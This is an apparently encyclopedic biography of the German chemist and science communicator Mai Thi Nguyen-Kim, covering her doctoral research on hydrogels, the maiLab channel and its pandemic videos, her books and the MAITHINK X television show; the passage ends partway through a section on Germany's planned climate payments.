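# Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim: from chemistry to maiLab and MAITHINK X

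## Chemistry, first videos and maiLab, 2006 to 2019

Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim (born 7 August 1987) is a German chemist, science journalist and television presenter. She became known for maiLab, a German-language YouTube science channel, and since October 2021 she has presented MAITHINK X, a science and entertainment show on the television channel ZDFneo. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW) described her as the best-known science communicator in the German-speaking world in *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim* (2026). Her maiLab videos about the coronavirus drew millions of viewers in 2020. She left the channel in 2023 (Henschel, Wingens and Dreyer, *Panoptikum 23-8 #PCST #MaiLab #Misperceptions*, April 2023).

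### ARD, ZDF and funk

Public broadcasters have paid for most of her work. Germany has two national ones, ARD and ZDF. ARD is an association of regional broadcasters, such as WDR in North Rhine-Westphalia, which make their own programmes and jointly run a national channel. ZDF is a single organisation based in Mainz, and its second channel, ZDFneo, is for younger adults. Both get most of their money from a fee that nearly every household pays, whether or not it has a television. On 1 October 2016 ARD and ZDF launched funk, a joint online network for teenagers and young adults, which they finance from the fee. funk commissions videos, often from people who already have a following on YouTube, and publishes them on platforms that young people already use, since it has no television channel of its own.

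### Studies and doctorate

Nguyen-Kim's parents emigrated from Vietnam, and according to the Aachen Engineering Award's *Spotlight on Dr. Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim*, her father worked as a chemist at BASF, the chemical company in Ludwigshafen. Her brother also became a chemist. In ZDF's *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim* (2025), an interview about a documentary on the chemistry of cooking, she traced her enthusiasm for chemistry and cooking to her father. At school she treated good marks as a sport but hid it because her classmates looked down on "nerds". When she had the best result in the class, she would blush and apologise, according to the Goethe-Institut's podcast episode *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim*.

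She finished school in 2006, studied chemistry at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz and spent part of her studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2012 she moved to RWTH Aachen University for her doctorate and joined Alexander Böker's group at the DWI, a research institute for interactive materials. She left Aachen in March 2015. She spent a research year at Harvard and at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Polymer Research in Potsdam. The University of Potsdam awarded her doctorate, and Böker remained her supervisor.

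Nguyen-Kim almost certainly completed her doctorate in 2017, the year given in the catalogue entries in Grafiati's *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Hydrogele'*. The entries give the thesis title as *Physikalische Hydrogele auf Polyurethan-Basis* ("Physical hydrogels based on polyurethane") and list it under two surnames, Nguyen-Kim and her married name, Leiendecker. TU Dortmund's *In an ideal world, there would be a ‘right to truthfulness’*, a report on a talk she gave there, dates the doctorate to summer 2016. But *PhD Student Nguyen-Kim on "funk"*, a notice from her old institute, DWI, dated 22 November 2016, describes her as still in the final phase of the thesis.

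A hydrogel is a loose network of long chain molecules (polymers) that holds a lot of water without dissolving in it. Jelly and soft contact lenses are examples. In a chemical hydrogel, permanent bonds hold the chains together, while in a physical hydrogel, weaker forces form links that can break and form again. Polyurethanes, the polymers in mattress foam and many varnishes, are conventionally turned into hydrogels using isocyanates. These are reactive and toxic, which is a serious drawback if the gel is supposed to set inside a living body.

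*Physical Polyurethane Hydrogels via Charge Shielding through Acids or Salts* (Leiendecker, Licht and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to avoid the isocyanates. Nguyen-Kim is the first author and Böker the last, and the subject is so close to the title of the thesis that the article very probably came out of it. The team started with polyurethanes that carry negative charges. In water these form tiny particles, which stay apart because like charges repel, so the mixture remains liquid. The team then added an acid or a salt, either of which releases positively charged ions that gather around the negative charges and shield them from one another. This weakens the repulsion, so the particles come close enough to stick together and the liquid sets.

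The team proposed this mechanism, and it let them tune the gels by changing the acidity, the amount of salt, the composition of the polymer, and whether the salt's ions carry a single or a double charge. The gels ranged from acidic (pH 4 to 5.5) to neutral. Their stiffness, measured as Young's modulus (how hard one must pull on a material to stretch it by a given fraction), ran from 10 to 140 kilopascals. This is soft compared with ordinary rubber, which measures about a thousand kilopascals or more. The gels also relaxed under stress, meaning that the force needed to hold them in a deformed shape dropped over time, and they recovered well after release.

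Nguyen-Kim usually describes her research by its medical purpose. In Dortmund she said that she had looked for ways to deliver cancer drugs to the right place in the body. In a 2021 interview for the magazines *Nachrichten aus der Chemie* and *ChemistryViews*, she told Remenyi and Koester that she had worked on drug delivery and on something like lipid envelopes for siRNA, short strands of genetic material that can switch genes off. The article on the gels is about the material and reports no drug trials. The two descriptions are compatible, because a non-toxic gel that sets on the spot is an obvious candidate for holding a drug where a doctor wants it.

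### The job at BASF

BASF offered her a job, but she turned it down to go into science communication. According to the Goethe-Institut's podcast, which refers to the company only as "a large chemical company", she made the decision because of the evening news, which she watched with some fear as more and more people and politicians did not want to believe what researchers told them. "People once believed in what scientists had to say. Not anymore," she is quoted as saying. She wanted to change that and did not think she could do it from a laboratory.

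In Dortmund, she said instead that she had become a full-time communicator by chance. She had planned to "improve the world" through research. Then funk got in touch, and she decided to take a "sabbatical year" in science communication, which turned into a career. Both accounts are probably true. Her worry about the news explains why the offer appealed to her, and calling it a sabbatical suggests that she did not see herself as leaving chemistry for good.

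She gave Remenyi and Koester a reason that comes from her old field. She said there is little point in developing an excellent lipid envelope if people then refuse to have it injected into their arms. She said this in 2021, when mRNA vaccines were widely discussed, so some hindsight may have gone into it. She has also become more sceptical about how much explaining can achieve. According to the Aachen Engineering Award, she said that she started out with the "naive notion" that nobody can argue with scientific facts, and that she had to give it up.

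### From The Secret Life of Scientists to maiLab

She was already performing long before funk approached her. At Aachen she taught hip-hop, and she entered the "Dance your Ph.D." competition with a video in which she danced her research. She also took part in science slams, where researchers give short, entertaining talks about their work to a general audience. A video of one of her appearances at RWTH, from 2013, was still among the university's most-viewed on YouTube when she received the Aachen prize in 2022.

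She started her first YouTube channel, The Secret Life of Scientists, in 2015. TU Dortmund says this was during a stay at MIT. Her English-language publisher, Greystone Books, dates it to her time at Harvard in *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim*, which fits better because the MIT stay belonged to her earlier studies. Both universities are in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which may explain the mix-up. The channel was more about the people in the laboratory than about their results. She talked about life at MIT and Harvard and the daily routine of a chemistry student, made fun of certain types of scientist, and answered questions from school-leavers in the comments. She wanted to dispel the idea that scientists are male nerds without hobbies or friends. She has continued to play with that stereotype. In one video she appears with wild hair and a face black with soot, holding test tubes of pink and blue liquid,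 and remarks that she wears too much make-up for the explosion to show. According to the DWI, the channel had an audience of a little over ten thousand by November 2016.

That persuaded funk, which was looking for presenters, to take her on. Her new channel, schönschlau, started in 2016 while she was still writing her thesis. The DWI translates the name as "beautiful and smart", though in German it can also mean "pretty clever". Her subject shifted from scientists to science, especially everyday science. The first videos included one on the word "hangry", meaning bad-tempered from hunger, and one on the best time of the morning to drink coffee. In 2018 the channel became maiLab, a play on her first name, which sounds like the English "my".

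In May 2019, Jean-Paul Bertemes of the Luxembourg website science.lu asked Nguyen-Kim why science suited YouTube. She answered that a niche subject like science survives much more easily online than on television, and that she disagreed with the many scientists who think dry numbers and facts cannot find an audience. A television channel shows one programme at a time and needs a large share of the people watching at that time, whereas people can find an online video whenever they want it.

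She has since illustrated this by comparing science communication to an onion, both with Remenyi and Koester and in a 2026 interview with scilog, the magazine of the Austrian Science Fund. The original research papers are at the centre, detailed but open to few readers. TikTok and Instagram are the skin, superficial but visible to almost everybody, and a long maiLab video is somewhere in the middle. The communicator's job is to reach people at the outside and draw them inwards.

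Her audience differed somewhat from the one funk wanted to reach. She told Remenyi and Koester that she was considered one of the youngest people in public broadcasting, so colleagues assumed she reached eighteen-year-olds. But the eighteen-year-olds she met addressed her formally, as Germans do with older strangers. She thought she appealed to more girls and women than science channels with male presenters did. Until the pandemic, the comments under her videos were friendly and often in-depth, and the team hardly ever had to delete one or block anyone.

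### How a maiLab video came about

The fullest description of the work comes from the 2021 interview with Remenyi and Koester. At the time, maiLab had 1.3 million subscribers and a team of four, three of them scientists with doctorates. The team was probably different in the early years, but Nguyen-Kim said the filming had not changed much.

Nguyen-Kim explained in Dortmund that she chose topics either to make current debates more factual or to draw attention to things the public had not yet heard of. Researching a topic took weeks, sometimes months, and the team worked on several at once. They read the original studies. They also joined Facebook groups to find out what people were writing and which false claims were circulating, because, she said, scientists live in a bubble and often have no idea what misconceptions exist outside it.

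The finished script ran to about twenty minutes and left out most of what the team had read. It was deliberately dense, because YouTube viewers can rewind if they get lost. Filming was easier, and Nguyen-Kim did it alone at home with a camera on a tripod. Her standard was that her old doctoral supervisor should be able to watch the video with pride and without thinking "uh-oh".

One early example has a scare story as its title, "Fluorides calcify the brain!" Its accompanying text survives in prisma's *Fluoride verkalken das Gehirn!*, with the schönschlau links still in place and a list of sources at the end. The first source listed is a 2017 study by Morteza Bashash and colleagues from ELEMENT, a research project in Mexico. They measured women's fluoride exposure during pregnancy and tested their children's mental abilities at age four and again between six and twelve. Children of women with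 higher exposure did somewhat worse.

The worry has real research behind it and deserves a proper answer, but the study's findings are very different from the slogan. The study measured test scores, not calcium deposits in the brain, and it looked at exposure before birth, not at adults brushing their teeth. Because the researchers observed families and did not assign anyone a dose, other differences between the families could account for part of the result. A viewer who had picked up the slogan on Facebook could follow the link and check this. Nguyen-Kim also linked to a University of Michigan video about the project for viewers who would not finish a journal article.

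Nguyen-Kim doesn't expect many viewers to check her sources. Many papers are behind a paywall, most are in English, and some make no sense without scientific training. When Remenyi and Koester pointed out that conspiracy theorists also add pages of references, she agreed, and said they do so because they know that a layperson cannot check them. She said that her team reads the literature full time on the public's behalf, and that "in the end it boils down to trust". The source lists protect viewers indirectly by letting other scientists catch her mistakes, but most viewers still take her word for it.

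She tries to earn that trust by explaining how a result came about and by separating gut feeling from clues, and clues from evidence. Sometimes that leaves a video without an answer. She admits that maiLab's long videos on the weedkiller glyphosate and on antidepressants are unsatisfying as drama, because the viewer still does not know at the end whether glyphosate is harmful or whether antidepressants work. But the viewer does learn why the answer is uncertain. To test a drug properly, researchers give it to one group of patients and withhold it from a comparable group. With severely depressed people, that means leaving very ill patients untreated, which is hard to defend ethically, so the studies in this area are weak. A viewer who does not know this may conclude that somebody has paid each side. She told an interviewer around this time that the longer the research took, the better viewers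 received a video.

### Quarks and Terra X

Nguyen-Kim moved into television in 2018, when she joined Quarks, the science programme of the ARD station WDR. Its long-standing presenter Ranga Yogeshwar, a kind of early mentor to her according to the Aachen Engineering Award, left that November, and from then on she shared the presenting with Ralph Caspers. She also presented Terra X Lesch & Co, an online video series from ZDF's documentary brand Terra X. Its other presenters were Harald Lesch, an astrophysicist and one of the best-known explainers of science on German television, and Philip Häusser. By 2019 she was appearing for funk, WDR and ZDF at the same time.

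She found television harder in one respect. "People expect short and snappy answers that don't always exist in science," she said in Dortmund. Talk shows bother her most. On a typical one, she told Remenyi and Koester, a scientist who represents the consensus sits next to somebody whose opinion rests on weak evidence or none, and the format leaves no room to explain which is which. A twenty-minute video on her own channel had room for that explanation. She thinks the reason to invite a scientist is to learn what the strongest current evidence is, and that the guest's personal views matter much less.

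### Komisch, alles chemisch!

The Munich publisher Droemer published her first book, *Komisch, alles chemisch!*, in March 2019. lit.COLOGNE's *About Mai Thi Ngyuen-Kim* translates the title as "Funny How Everything is Chemistry!" and calls the book an immediate best seller. It reached number two on the German list. The English edition, *Chemistry for Breakfast*, followed in 2021.

The book explains the chemistry of an ordinary day, starting with the alarm clock. Waking up depends largely on hormones. In the dark the brain releases melatonin, which makes people sleepy, and morning light stops the release. The body also prepares for the day with cortisol, which raises blood sugar and alertness. Its level climbs through the last hours of the night and jumps again in the half-hour or so after waking. When a loud alarm goes off in a dark room, the melatonin is still there and the shock sets off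 adrenaline, the fight-or-flight hormone, so the sleeper is frightened and drowsy at the same time.

Coffee works through a different molecule, adenosine, which builds up in the brain while a person is awake and causes tiredness by binding to receptors. Caffeine is similar enough in shape to bind to the same receptors, but it does not activate them, and it blocks adenosine while it is there. Because cortisol already makes people alert right after waking, the advice is to wait an hour or so before the first cup, when cortisol has dropped. Her early schönschlau video about coffee addresses this question of timing. The effects of the hormones and receptors are well established. The advice about timing is a plausible inference from them, but there is much less direct evidence that people who wait end up more awake.

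### Awards in 2018 and 2019

maiLab and Nguyen-Kim won four awards in 2018. According to uklitag's *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim*, maiLab won the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for quality in online media. In November it also won the German Web Video Award. Nguyen-Kim personally received the Georg von Holtzbrinck Prize for science journalism, and *Medium Magazin*, a trade magazine for the German press, named her among its journalists of the year. The last two are more surprising, because she had been a doctoral student until the year before. Both recognised her as a journalist, which is how she sees herself. She said in Dortmund that a communicator translates facts so that more people understand them, while a journalist also has to assess them critically.

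Nguyen-Kim then won the Hanns Joachim Friedrichs Award, a prize for television journalism, in May 2019. WDR's announcement called her an *Ausnahmetalent*, "exceptional talent". Friedrichs presented ARD's late news programme Tagesthemen, and German journalists still quote his maxim that a good reporter does not make common cause with anything, even a good thing. That maxim can seem to conflict with her reason for going into journalism, which was that she wanted people to believe scientists again. She would answer that she takes the side of the evidence, as do all scientists and journalists who do their jobs properly.

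## The pandemic and the book on disputed science, 2020 and 2021

On 2 April 2020, eleven days after Germany's federal and state governments agreed to restrict contact between people, Nguyen-Kim returned from parental leave with a maiLab video called *Corona geht gerade erst los* ("Corona is only just getting started"). According to Siebert's *Thirst for knowledge* (2021), an article on German science channels, it was the most successful German YouTube video of the year, with 6.6 million views.

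### Why a flatter curve was not enough

The slogan of those weeks was "flatten the curve", which meant slowing the spread of the virus so that hospitals would not have to treat everybody at once. Nguyen-Kim objected that flattening the curve would also prolong the epidemic, and that ending it could take far too long.

The argument starts with the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The German Society for Epidemiology, DGEpi (2020), assumed a value of 2.5 for a Germany without any measures. At that value, growth stops by itself once 60% of people are immune, because 1.5 of the 2.5 people each patient would have infected are then protected. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity. The share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, so a reproduction number of 3 requires 67%.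 Without a vaccine, reaching 60% in a country of 83 million people means about 50 million infections.

Some of those 50 million would need intensive care. DGEpi estimated that if the virus had spread freely, Germany would have needed well over 50,000 intensive-care beds by April or May 2020. It had about 28,000 before the pandemic, many of them occupied by other patients. So the infections would have to be spread out enough for there to be sufficient beds, and the question was how long that would take.

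The infection modeller Michael Meyer-Hermann and his team calculated that with a reproduction number of exactly 1, Covid patients would fill around 10,000 intensive-care beds for a whole year, according to a release on the science news service idw. Meyer-Hermann thought the health system could just about cope with that. But after that year only about 1% of the population would have had the virus, and at that rate it would take sixty years to reach 60%.

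Sixty years is almost certainly too long an estimate. If 1% of the population, or 830,000 people, were infected in a year, 10,000 beds would provide more than four days of intensive care per infection, yet most infected people never went to hospital. The model was probably based mainly on infections confirmed by a test. If one infected person in a hundred needs a bed for fifteen days, the same beds allow about 24 million infections a year, and herd immunity takes two years. That is still a very long time to hold an epidemic at exactly the right speed. If one infection in two hundred is fatal even with good care, 50 million infections would also cause 250,000 deaths. A vaccine was therefore the realistic way out, and the country had to keep infections low until it arrived.

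### Tagesthemen, Lanz and the argument about easing

The video quickly took Nguyen-Kim onto the evening news programme Tagesthemen. In *Mein Corona Senf Teil 6*, a column on DocCheck, a website for medical professionals, a practising doctor called the video "fantastic" and noted that it had even led to a commentary on the programme. Nguyen-Kim spoke about herd immunity in that slot, which is reserved for a journalist's opinion, around 9 April.

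The timing mattered because politicians were about to decide how to relax the rules. On 15 April the federal and state governments allowed shops of up to 800 square metres to reopen. Some states soon went further and let DIY stores, furniture shops and outlet centres open too. In the same week Nguyen-Kim criticised the easing on ZDF's talk show Markus Lanz. Chancellor Angela Merkel told parliament on 23 April that the states were moving too quickly.

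A report from the following day shows why small changes worried people who had followed the argument about the reproduction number. CoVid Simulator (2020), a forecasting project, put the German average at 0.6 and expected almost every state to have enough beds if it stayed there. If it immediately returned to 1.15, its average before 2 April, some states would run out within eight weeks. A thousand infected people lead to about 80 new infections in the fifth round of transmission at 0.6, and to about 2,000 at 1.15. A few more meetings per person per week, which nobody would notice at the time, might be enough to raise the reproduction number from 0.6 to 1.15.

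There were also serious arguments for easing the restrictions. DGEpi considered them effective but called them a severe intrusion on civil rights, and said politicians and the public must keep re-examining whether they were justified. The reproduction number cannot determine how much freedom people should give up to preserve a given number of intensive-care beds.

Most of the reasoning in the video held up. Infections rose steeply again in the autumn of 2020, and Germany went back into lockdown. The number of Covid patients in intensive care peaked at just under 6,000 in January 2021, below the 10,000 in Meyer-Hermann's calculation. Vaccination began in the last days of December 2020, sooner than most experts had expected in the spring. The least accurate assumption, which nearly everybody shared at the time, was that the epidemic would end when enough people were immune. Protection against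 infection faded and new variants could evade it, so people caught the virus again. Vaccines and earlier infections made the disease much less dangerous but did not stop the virus from circulating.

### Hostile comments and the question of expertise

Nguyen-Kim's comment section, friendly in the early years, became more hostile during the pandemic. She told Remenyi and Koester that people were posting her videos in Telegram groups, whose members then came together to click "dislike" and leave abuse, evidently without having watched properly. Her team had to start blocking people and deleting comments. She said insults did not bother her much, but the other viewers needed room for a factual exchange. In 2021 she addressed those viewers in a video with the words "We need to talk", and many who had never commented before wrote to support her.

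Some of the hostility was more personal. In the foreword to her second book, she recalls that Attila Hildmann, a vegan cook who had become a prominent conspiracy theorist, tried one day to provoke her into filing a criminal complaint. The next day a well-known virologist, whom she does not name, sent her a subtly threatening email and copied in a lawyer.

Remenyi and Koester also raised the problem that the public had come to see her as an expert. She agreed that this was "fundamentally not good". Some interview requests made her think people saw her as the expert on everything, which she called nonsense. She describes herself as an expert in science communication, not in any scientific subject. This is a reasonable answer for a maiLab video, where she reports other people's research and lists her sources. It is less convincing for a talk show, where viewers see a guest with a doctorate and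 may not notice that it is in polymer chemistry.

### Die kleinste gemeinsame Wirklichkeit

*Die kleinste gemeinsame Wirklichkeit* appeared on 1 March 2021 and reached number one on the *Spiegel* bestseller list, according to the retailer jpc. The title means roughly "the smallest shared reality" and plays on the German for "lowest common denominator". Nguyen-Kim (2021) starts from the observation that facts, opinions, fantasies and fears have run together into what she calls a big mush. She wants to find out what people can agree on, since an argument works only if both sides share common ground. She also looks for where the facts stop, which she considers more exciting, because beyond that point people are fully entitled to throw their opinions at each other.

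Eight chapters each take a disputed question:

- whether to legalise drugs
- whether video games make people violent
- why women earn less than men
- how the pharmaceutical industry compares with alternative medicine
- how safe vaccines are
- how far intelligence is heritable
- whether women and men think differently
- whether animal experiments are ethically defensible

A ninth deals with scientific consensus and with how to argue better.

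### Which drug does the most harm?

Nguyen-Kim opens the chapter on drugs with the trick question of whether a drug's harmfulness should decide its legal status. She then turns to David Nutt, a British psychopharmacologist who in 2009 described a dangerous and overlooked addiction called "equasy", which he revealed halfway through the article to be horse riding. He wrote that it caused over a hundred traffic accidents and about ten deaths a year in Britain, and that even children had it. British law put ecstasy in the strictest class of drugs, with up to seven years in prison for possession, although riding accidents did more damage. Later in 2009 the home secretary dismissed Nutt as chairman of the government's advisory council on drugs. Nguyen-Kim enjoys the joke but points out that the comparison fails when addiction is taken into account.

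In 2010 Nutt and his colleagues published a ranking of twenty drugs in *The Lancet*, with alcohol at the top. The ranking seems to show that most countries' drug laws are irrational, and many people have used it to argue this. Nguyen-Kim instead asks how the experts arrived at the scores. They first listed 16 kinds of harm, from fatal overdoses to broken families and toxic waste from production. For each kind, they gave the worst drug 100 points and scored the others in proportion, so a drug half as harmful got 50. Finally they decided how much each kind of harm should count and added up the weighted scores.

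Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 54. Alcohol's total consists of 26 points for harm to users and 46 for harm to others. The corresponding figures are 34 and 21 for heroin, and 37 and 17 for crack. If only harm to users counted, crack would come first and alcohol would drop behind heroin and methamphetamine. Alcohol's lead is fairly robust, since crack would overtake it only if harm to others counted for less than two fifths of the weight the panel gave it. But chemistry and medicine cannot determine what that weight should be. Alcohol does so much harm to others partly because so many people drink it, and they drink it partly because it is legal.

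Even a perfect ranking of drugs would not show what a ban achieves. On American Prohibition, Nguyen-Kim cites the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, who estimated that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level and then climbed back to 60 or 70%. On Portugal, which decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2001, she cites an enthusiastic report, an article calling the success a fallacy, and a study by Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens of how both sides had interpreted the evidence. She also cites the dispute over the ranking itself, which Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues rejected as a basis for drug laws in the journal *Addiction*. Nutt answered that the best should not be the enemy of the good. Nguyen-Kim makes a good argument against the existing drug classes and lists the questions it leaves open, but she does not prove that cannabis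 should be legal.

### How to test a study

The chapter on video games is the most thorough about method. In a common laboratory test of aggression, participants punish a supposed opponent with a blast of noise, and researchers record its loudness and length. It is doubtful whether this has much to do with hitting somebody. Researchers can also score the test in many ways, such as by average loudness, longest blast, or the first blast only. Malte Elson and colleagues, whom Nguyen-Kim cites, showed that the choice of scoring method can change the result of the same experiment.

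That flexibility allows p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tries twenty independent analyses on data with no real effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one such result. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, is a good safeguard, and the chapter draws on several preregistered studies of games. Another safeguard is to repeat studies. The best-known attempt, also among her sources, repeated 100 psychology studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

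Researchers also disagree about the size of the effect. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined many studies of children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.06 between gaming and aggression. Squaring that figure shows that gaming accounts statistically for less than half a percent of the differences in aggression between them. Other researchers calculated larger values, and the two camps have argued for years in what Nguyen-Kim calls a "meta-war" over a tiny effect. A real effect can be too small to matter for the question people care about, whether games produce violent criminals.

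In other chapters the main danger is misreading a correct number. In 2014 women in Germany earned about 22% less per hour than men, according to the Federal Statistical Office. Compared with men in similar jobs, with similar qualifications and hours, they earned about 6% less. Both figures are correct, but Nguyen-Kim warns against taking the 6% as the part due to discrimination. It may be too high, because the statisticians lacked data on things like career breaks. It may also be too low, because when a boss passes a woman over for promotion, the adjustment compares her with men in the lower-paid job and leaves out the pay she lost.

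Heritability is even easier to misunderstand. It is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. The chapter's title says that the number of our fingers is less heritable than the result of an IQ test. Although genes give people ten fingers, they explain hardly any of the variation in that number, because nearly everyone is born with ten and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents.

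One of her sources, a study of 11,000 pairs of twins, found that the heritability of intelligence rises from 41% at age nine to 66% at seventeen. The figure applies to a population under particular conditions and changes with them, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of a teenager's intelligence comes from genes. If every child had equally good schools, heritability would rise, because schooling would account for less of the variation in intelligence.

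The vaccine chapter turned out to be the most topical. It covers Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine from 2009 that caused narcolepsy, a severe sleep disorder, in some young people. Finnish researchers estimated one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated children and teenagers. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 of them would produce about one extra case on average, too few to distinguish from coincidence. Nguyen-Kim concludes that rare side effects always show up only after approval. Two weeks after the book came out, Germany suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine because of rare blood clots in the brain.

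### Reception and the question of values

The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, the German Non-Fiction Prize, praised her for explaining what valid data are and where interpretation begins, as entertainingly and calmly as in her videos. Die PTA (2021), a magazine for pharmacy assistants, also recommended the book but warned that it requires the reader's full attention. Its reviewer highlighted the passage on homeopathy, whose sugar pills German law treats as medicines without the usual proof that they work, and said the law could do with reform.

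A sceptic could object that choosing the questions is already a judgement. Researchers can study whether herd immunity is possible or how to get to zero cases fastest, and the physicist Viola Priesemann, who modelled the pandemic, calls that choice political in itself in *Ausbreitung von COVID-19 und Strategien der Eindämmung*. The same applies to a book that covers how harmful drugs are before it covers what prison does to the people who take them. A related worry is that appealing to scientific consensus, or "the science", can shut down a debate about values.

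Nguyen-Kim anticipates the second worry better than the first. In the foreword she asks whether "the science" exists, and observes that Greta Thunberg's call to unite behind it seems more complicated after the pandemic. In the subtitle of the last chapter she calls for better arguments, not fewer. In the chapter on animal experiments she treats weighing harms and benefits as an ethical discussion that facts can inform but not settle. But even if fact and opinion are kept separate, someone still has to decide which facts are worth collecting for a shared set.

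### The Max Planck Society and the awards of 2020 and 2021

In June 2020 the Max Planck Society, which runs more than eighty research institutes, elected Nguyen-Kim, then 32, to its senate. The senate decides, among other things, whether to open or close institutes, and its members include people from politics, business and the media as well as scientists.

On 1 October 2020 she received the Federal Cross of Merit, alongside recipients including the virologist Christian Drosten and the pianist Igor Levit. Drosten had also become well known for explaining the pandemic, through a podcast with the broadcaster NDR. That year she also won the Heinz Oberhummer Award for Science Communication, an Austrian prize, and the German Chemical Society's prize for journalists and writers. She told Remenyi and Koester that the chemists' recognition meant a lot to her. In May 2021 she won the Grimme-Preis,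 one of the most important German television awards, for her journalism on Covid-19. By then she was preparing her own show for ZDFneo.

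## MAITHINK X on ZDFneo, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Nguyen-Kim moved most of her television work from WDR to ZDF. She left Quarks, began presenting documentaries for Terra X, and got her own programme on ZDFneo, MAITHINK X – Die Show ("The Show"), which started on 24 October.

At Quarks, she had been one of two presenters of a programme that began long before her career. The credits in Grimme-Institut's *62. Grimme-Preis 2026* (2026) list her as both presenter and scientific lead of MAITHINK X, so she is also responsible for the content. That responsibility was probably a large part of the show's appeal to her, given her complaint that television expects short, snappy answers. On her own show she could spend half an hour on a question, as she did on YouTube.

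maiLab was part of funk, which ARD and ZDF run together, so she could keep making it after the move. According to GDNÄ's *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim honoured with Lorenz Oken Medal*, she also hosted the funk channel Auf Klo ("On the Loo") for a time, as well as chemistry and mathematics lessons in the funk series musstewissen ("things you have to know"). From October 2021 she made maiLab and a television show at the same time.

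### The end of maiLab

She worked on both maiLab and MAITHINK X for about a year and a half. Henschel and colleagues reported her departure from maiLab on 20 April 2023. The workload is the most likely reason. A maiLab video took weeks or months to research, and the television show needed a new subject every Sunday during each season. She also had a second child in 2023 and took parental leave.

After Nguyen-Kim left maiLab, its YouTube channel continued under the name MAITHINK X and now carries the television episodes and shorter clips. According to scilog, it had 1.4 million subscribers in 2022 and about 1.5 million in 2026, so most of them probably subscribed when it was still maiLab. This gave the show a large online audience that a small channel like ZDFneo could not have supplied. However, the subscriber count is a poor guide to how many people watch an episode, since people rarely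 unsubscribe.

### Half an hour on one question

Each episode deals with one disputed subject. The production company, btf, describes the programme on its web page as a science show "without the fuss and the bang". Nguyen-Kim stands in front of a large LED screen and takes the audience through studies and statistics. Short films, live experiments, songs, game shows and the occasional dance break up her presentation.

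btf also made Neo Magazin Royale, the satirical show with which Jan Böhmermann became famous, and Hanna Käßbohrer, the executive producer of MAITHINK X, used to run its editorial team. The head writer, Katharina Adick, is a science journalist who also works for Quarks and Terra X. In 2025 the show had ten writers, three of them with doctorates. maiLab's whole team in 2021 had been four people.

Comedy can be part of the show's argument. The episode of 3 April 2022 was about "the clogging-up of science" and Hanna, a fictional biologist in a video that Germany's research ministry had used to defend the law on fixed-term contracts at universities. The law generally allows six years of such contracts before the doctorate and six after it, and the ministry said in the video that turnover keeps one generation from clogging up the system. Researchers facing the end of their own contracts responded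 with the slogan "I am Hanna".

The Aachen Engineering Award describes Nguyen-Kim bouncing through doctoral studies as the video-game plumber Super Mario, and the actress Jasna Fritzi Bauer cleaning a drainpipe. Both scenes, which almost certainly belong to this episode, take the ministry's metaphor literally. Showing researchers as dirt in a pipe helps viewers quickly understand why the researchers were offended. The jokes cannot show whether permanent contracts would leave enough jobs for the next generation, which was the ministry's actual concern.

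Nguyen-Kim makes all this effort because, as she said in Aachen, "the 'all you need is good arguments' approach is no longer enough." In an April 2026 lecture at the Austrian Academy of Sciences about how science competes for attention, she advised starting with the packaging.

One episode in ChemistryViews' list is titled *Homöopathie wirkt doch* ("Homeopathy does work after all"). People often do feel better after taking homeopathic pills, but good trials have not shown that the pills do more than a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. The title is meant to attract people on both sides of the argument, but somebody who scrolls past without watching may take away the opposite of what the research supports.

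### MAITHINK Xperts

The half-hour episodes contain many jokes and leave little time for researchers to talk. Since 2025, longer conversations called MAITHINK Xperts have accompanied many episodes. The show's page on ZDF's website, *MAITHINK X*, lists conversations of 22 to 36 minutes, usually with one specialist. The virologist Isabella Eckerle talked about the role of animals in the emergence of viruses, and the social psychologist Aileen Oeberst discussed whether people can have buried memories.

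Some of the conversations also include a guest with personal experience of the subject. The pain specialist Johannes Horlemann appeared with Ina Berking, who lives with chronic pain. For the conversation on migration, Nguyen-Kim invited Tahsin Mirza, who talked about his own experience, and Nihad El-Kayed, who studies migration and inequality. In March 2026 she spoke to Carmen Scheibenbogen, who researches ME/CFS, and Natalie Grams, who has it. ME/CFS is a severe illness that often follows an infection and gets worse after exertion. Grams is also a doctor who once practised homeopathy and became one of its best-known critics in Germany.

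In this format, a patient and a specialist who knows the studies talk for almost half an hour, the kind of conversation Nguyen-Kim found missing from talk shows. The patient can describe how an illness affects a working day, and the specialist can explain how common it is and which treatment helps most people. One patient's experience can't answer those last two questions, though television often uses a moving case as if it did.

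### One episode: who pays for climate protection?

The episode of 9 March 2025 was about why Germans had not received their "climate money", a planned return of carbon price revenue to the public in equal payments. According to the listings site Episode Calendar, the episode started from the problem that low-income households bear too much of the cost of climate protection although they cause few emissions, while wealthier households emit more and feel the higher energy prices less. Many people were already cutting back on heating. The episode presented the payment as one available solution.

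The arithmetic behind the idea is simple. In 2024 suppliers of petrol, gas and heating oil in Germany paid 45 euros for every tonne of carbon dioxide and passed the cost on to their customers. The state took in about 13 billion euros, or roughly 155 euros per inhabitant. Suppose it had paid out all of it:

| Emissions from fuel and heating | Extra cost | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | €90 | €155 | €65 gained |
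| 6 tonnes | €270 | €155 | €115 lost |

Both people would still save 45 euros by avoiding a tonne, because the payment does not depend on how much they emit. That is the main advantage over making petrol cheaper, which would help drivers but remove the reason to drive less.

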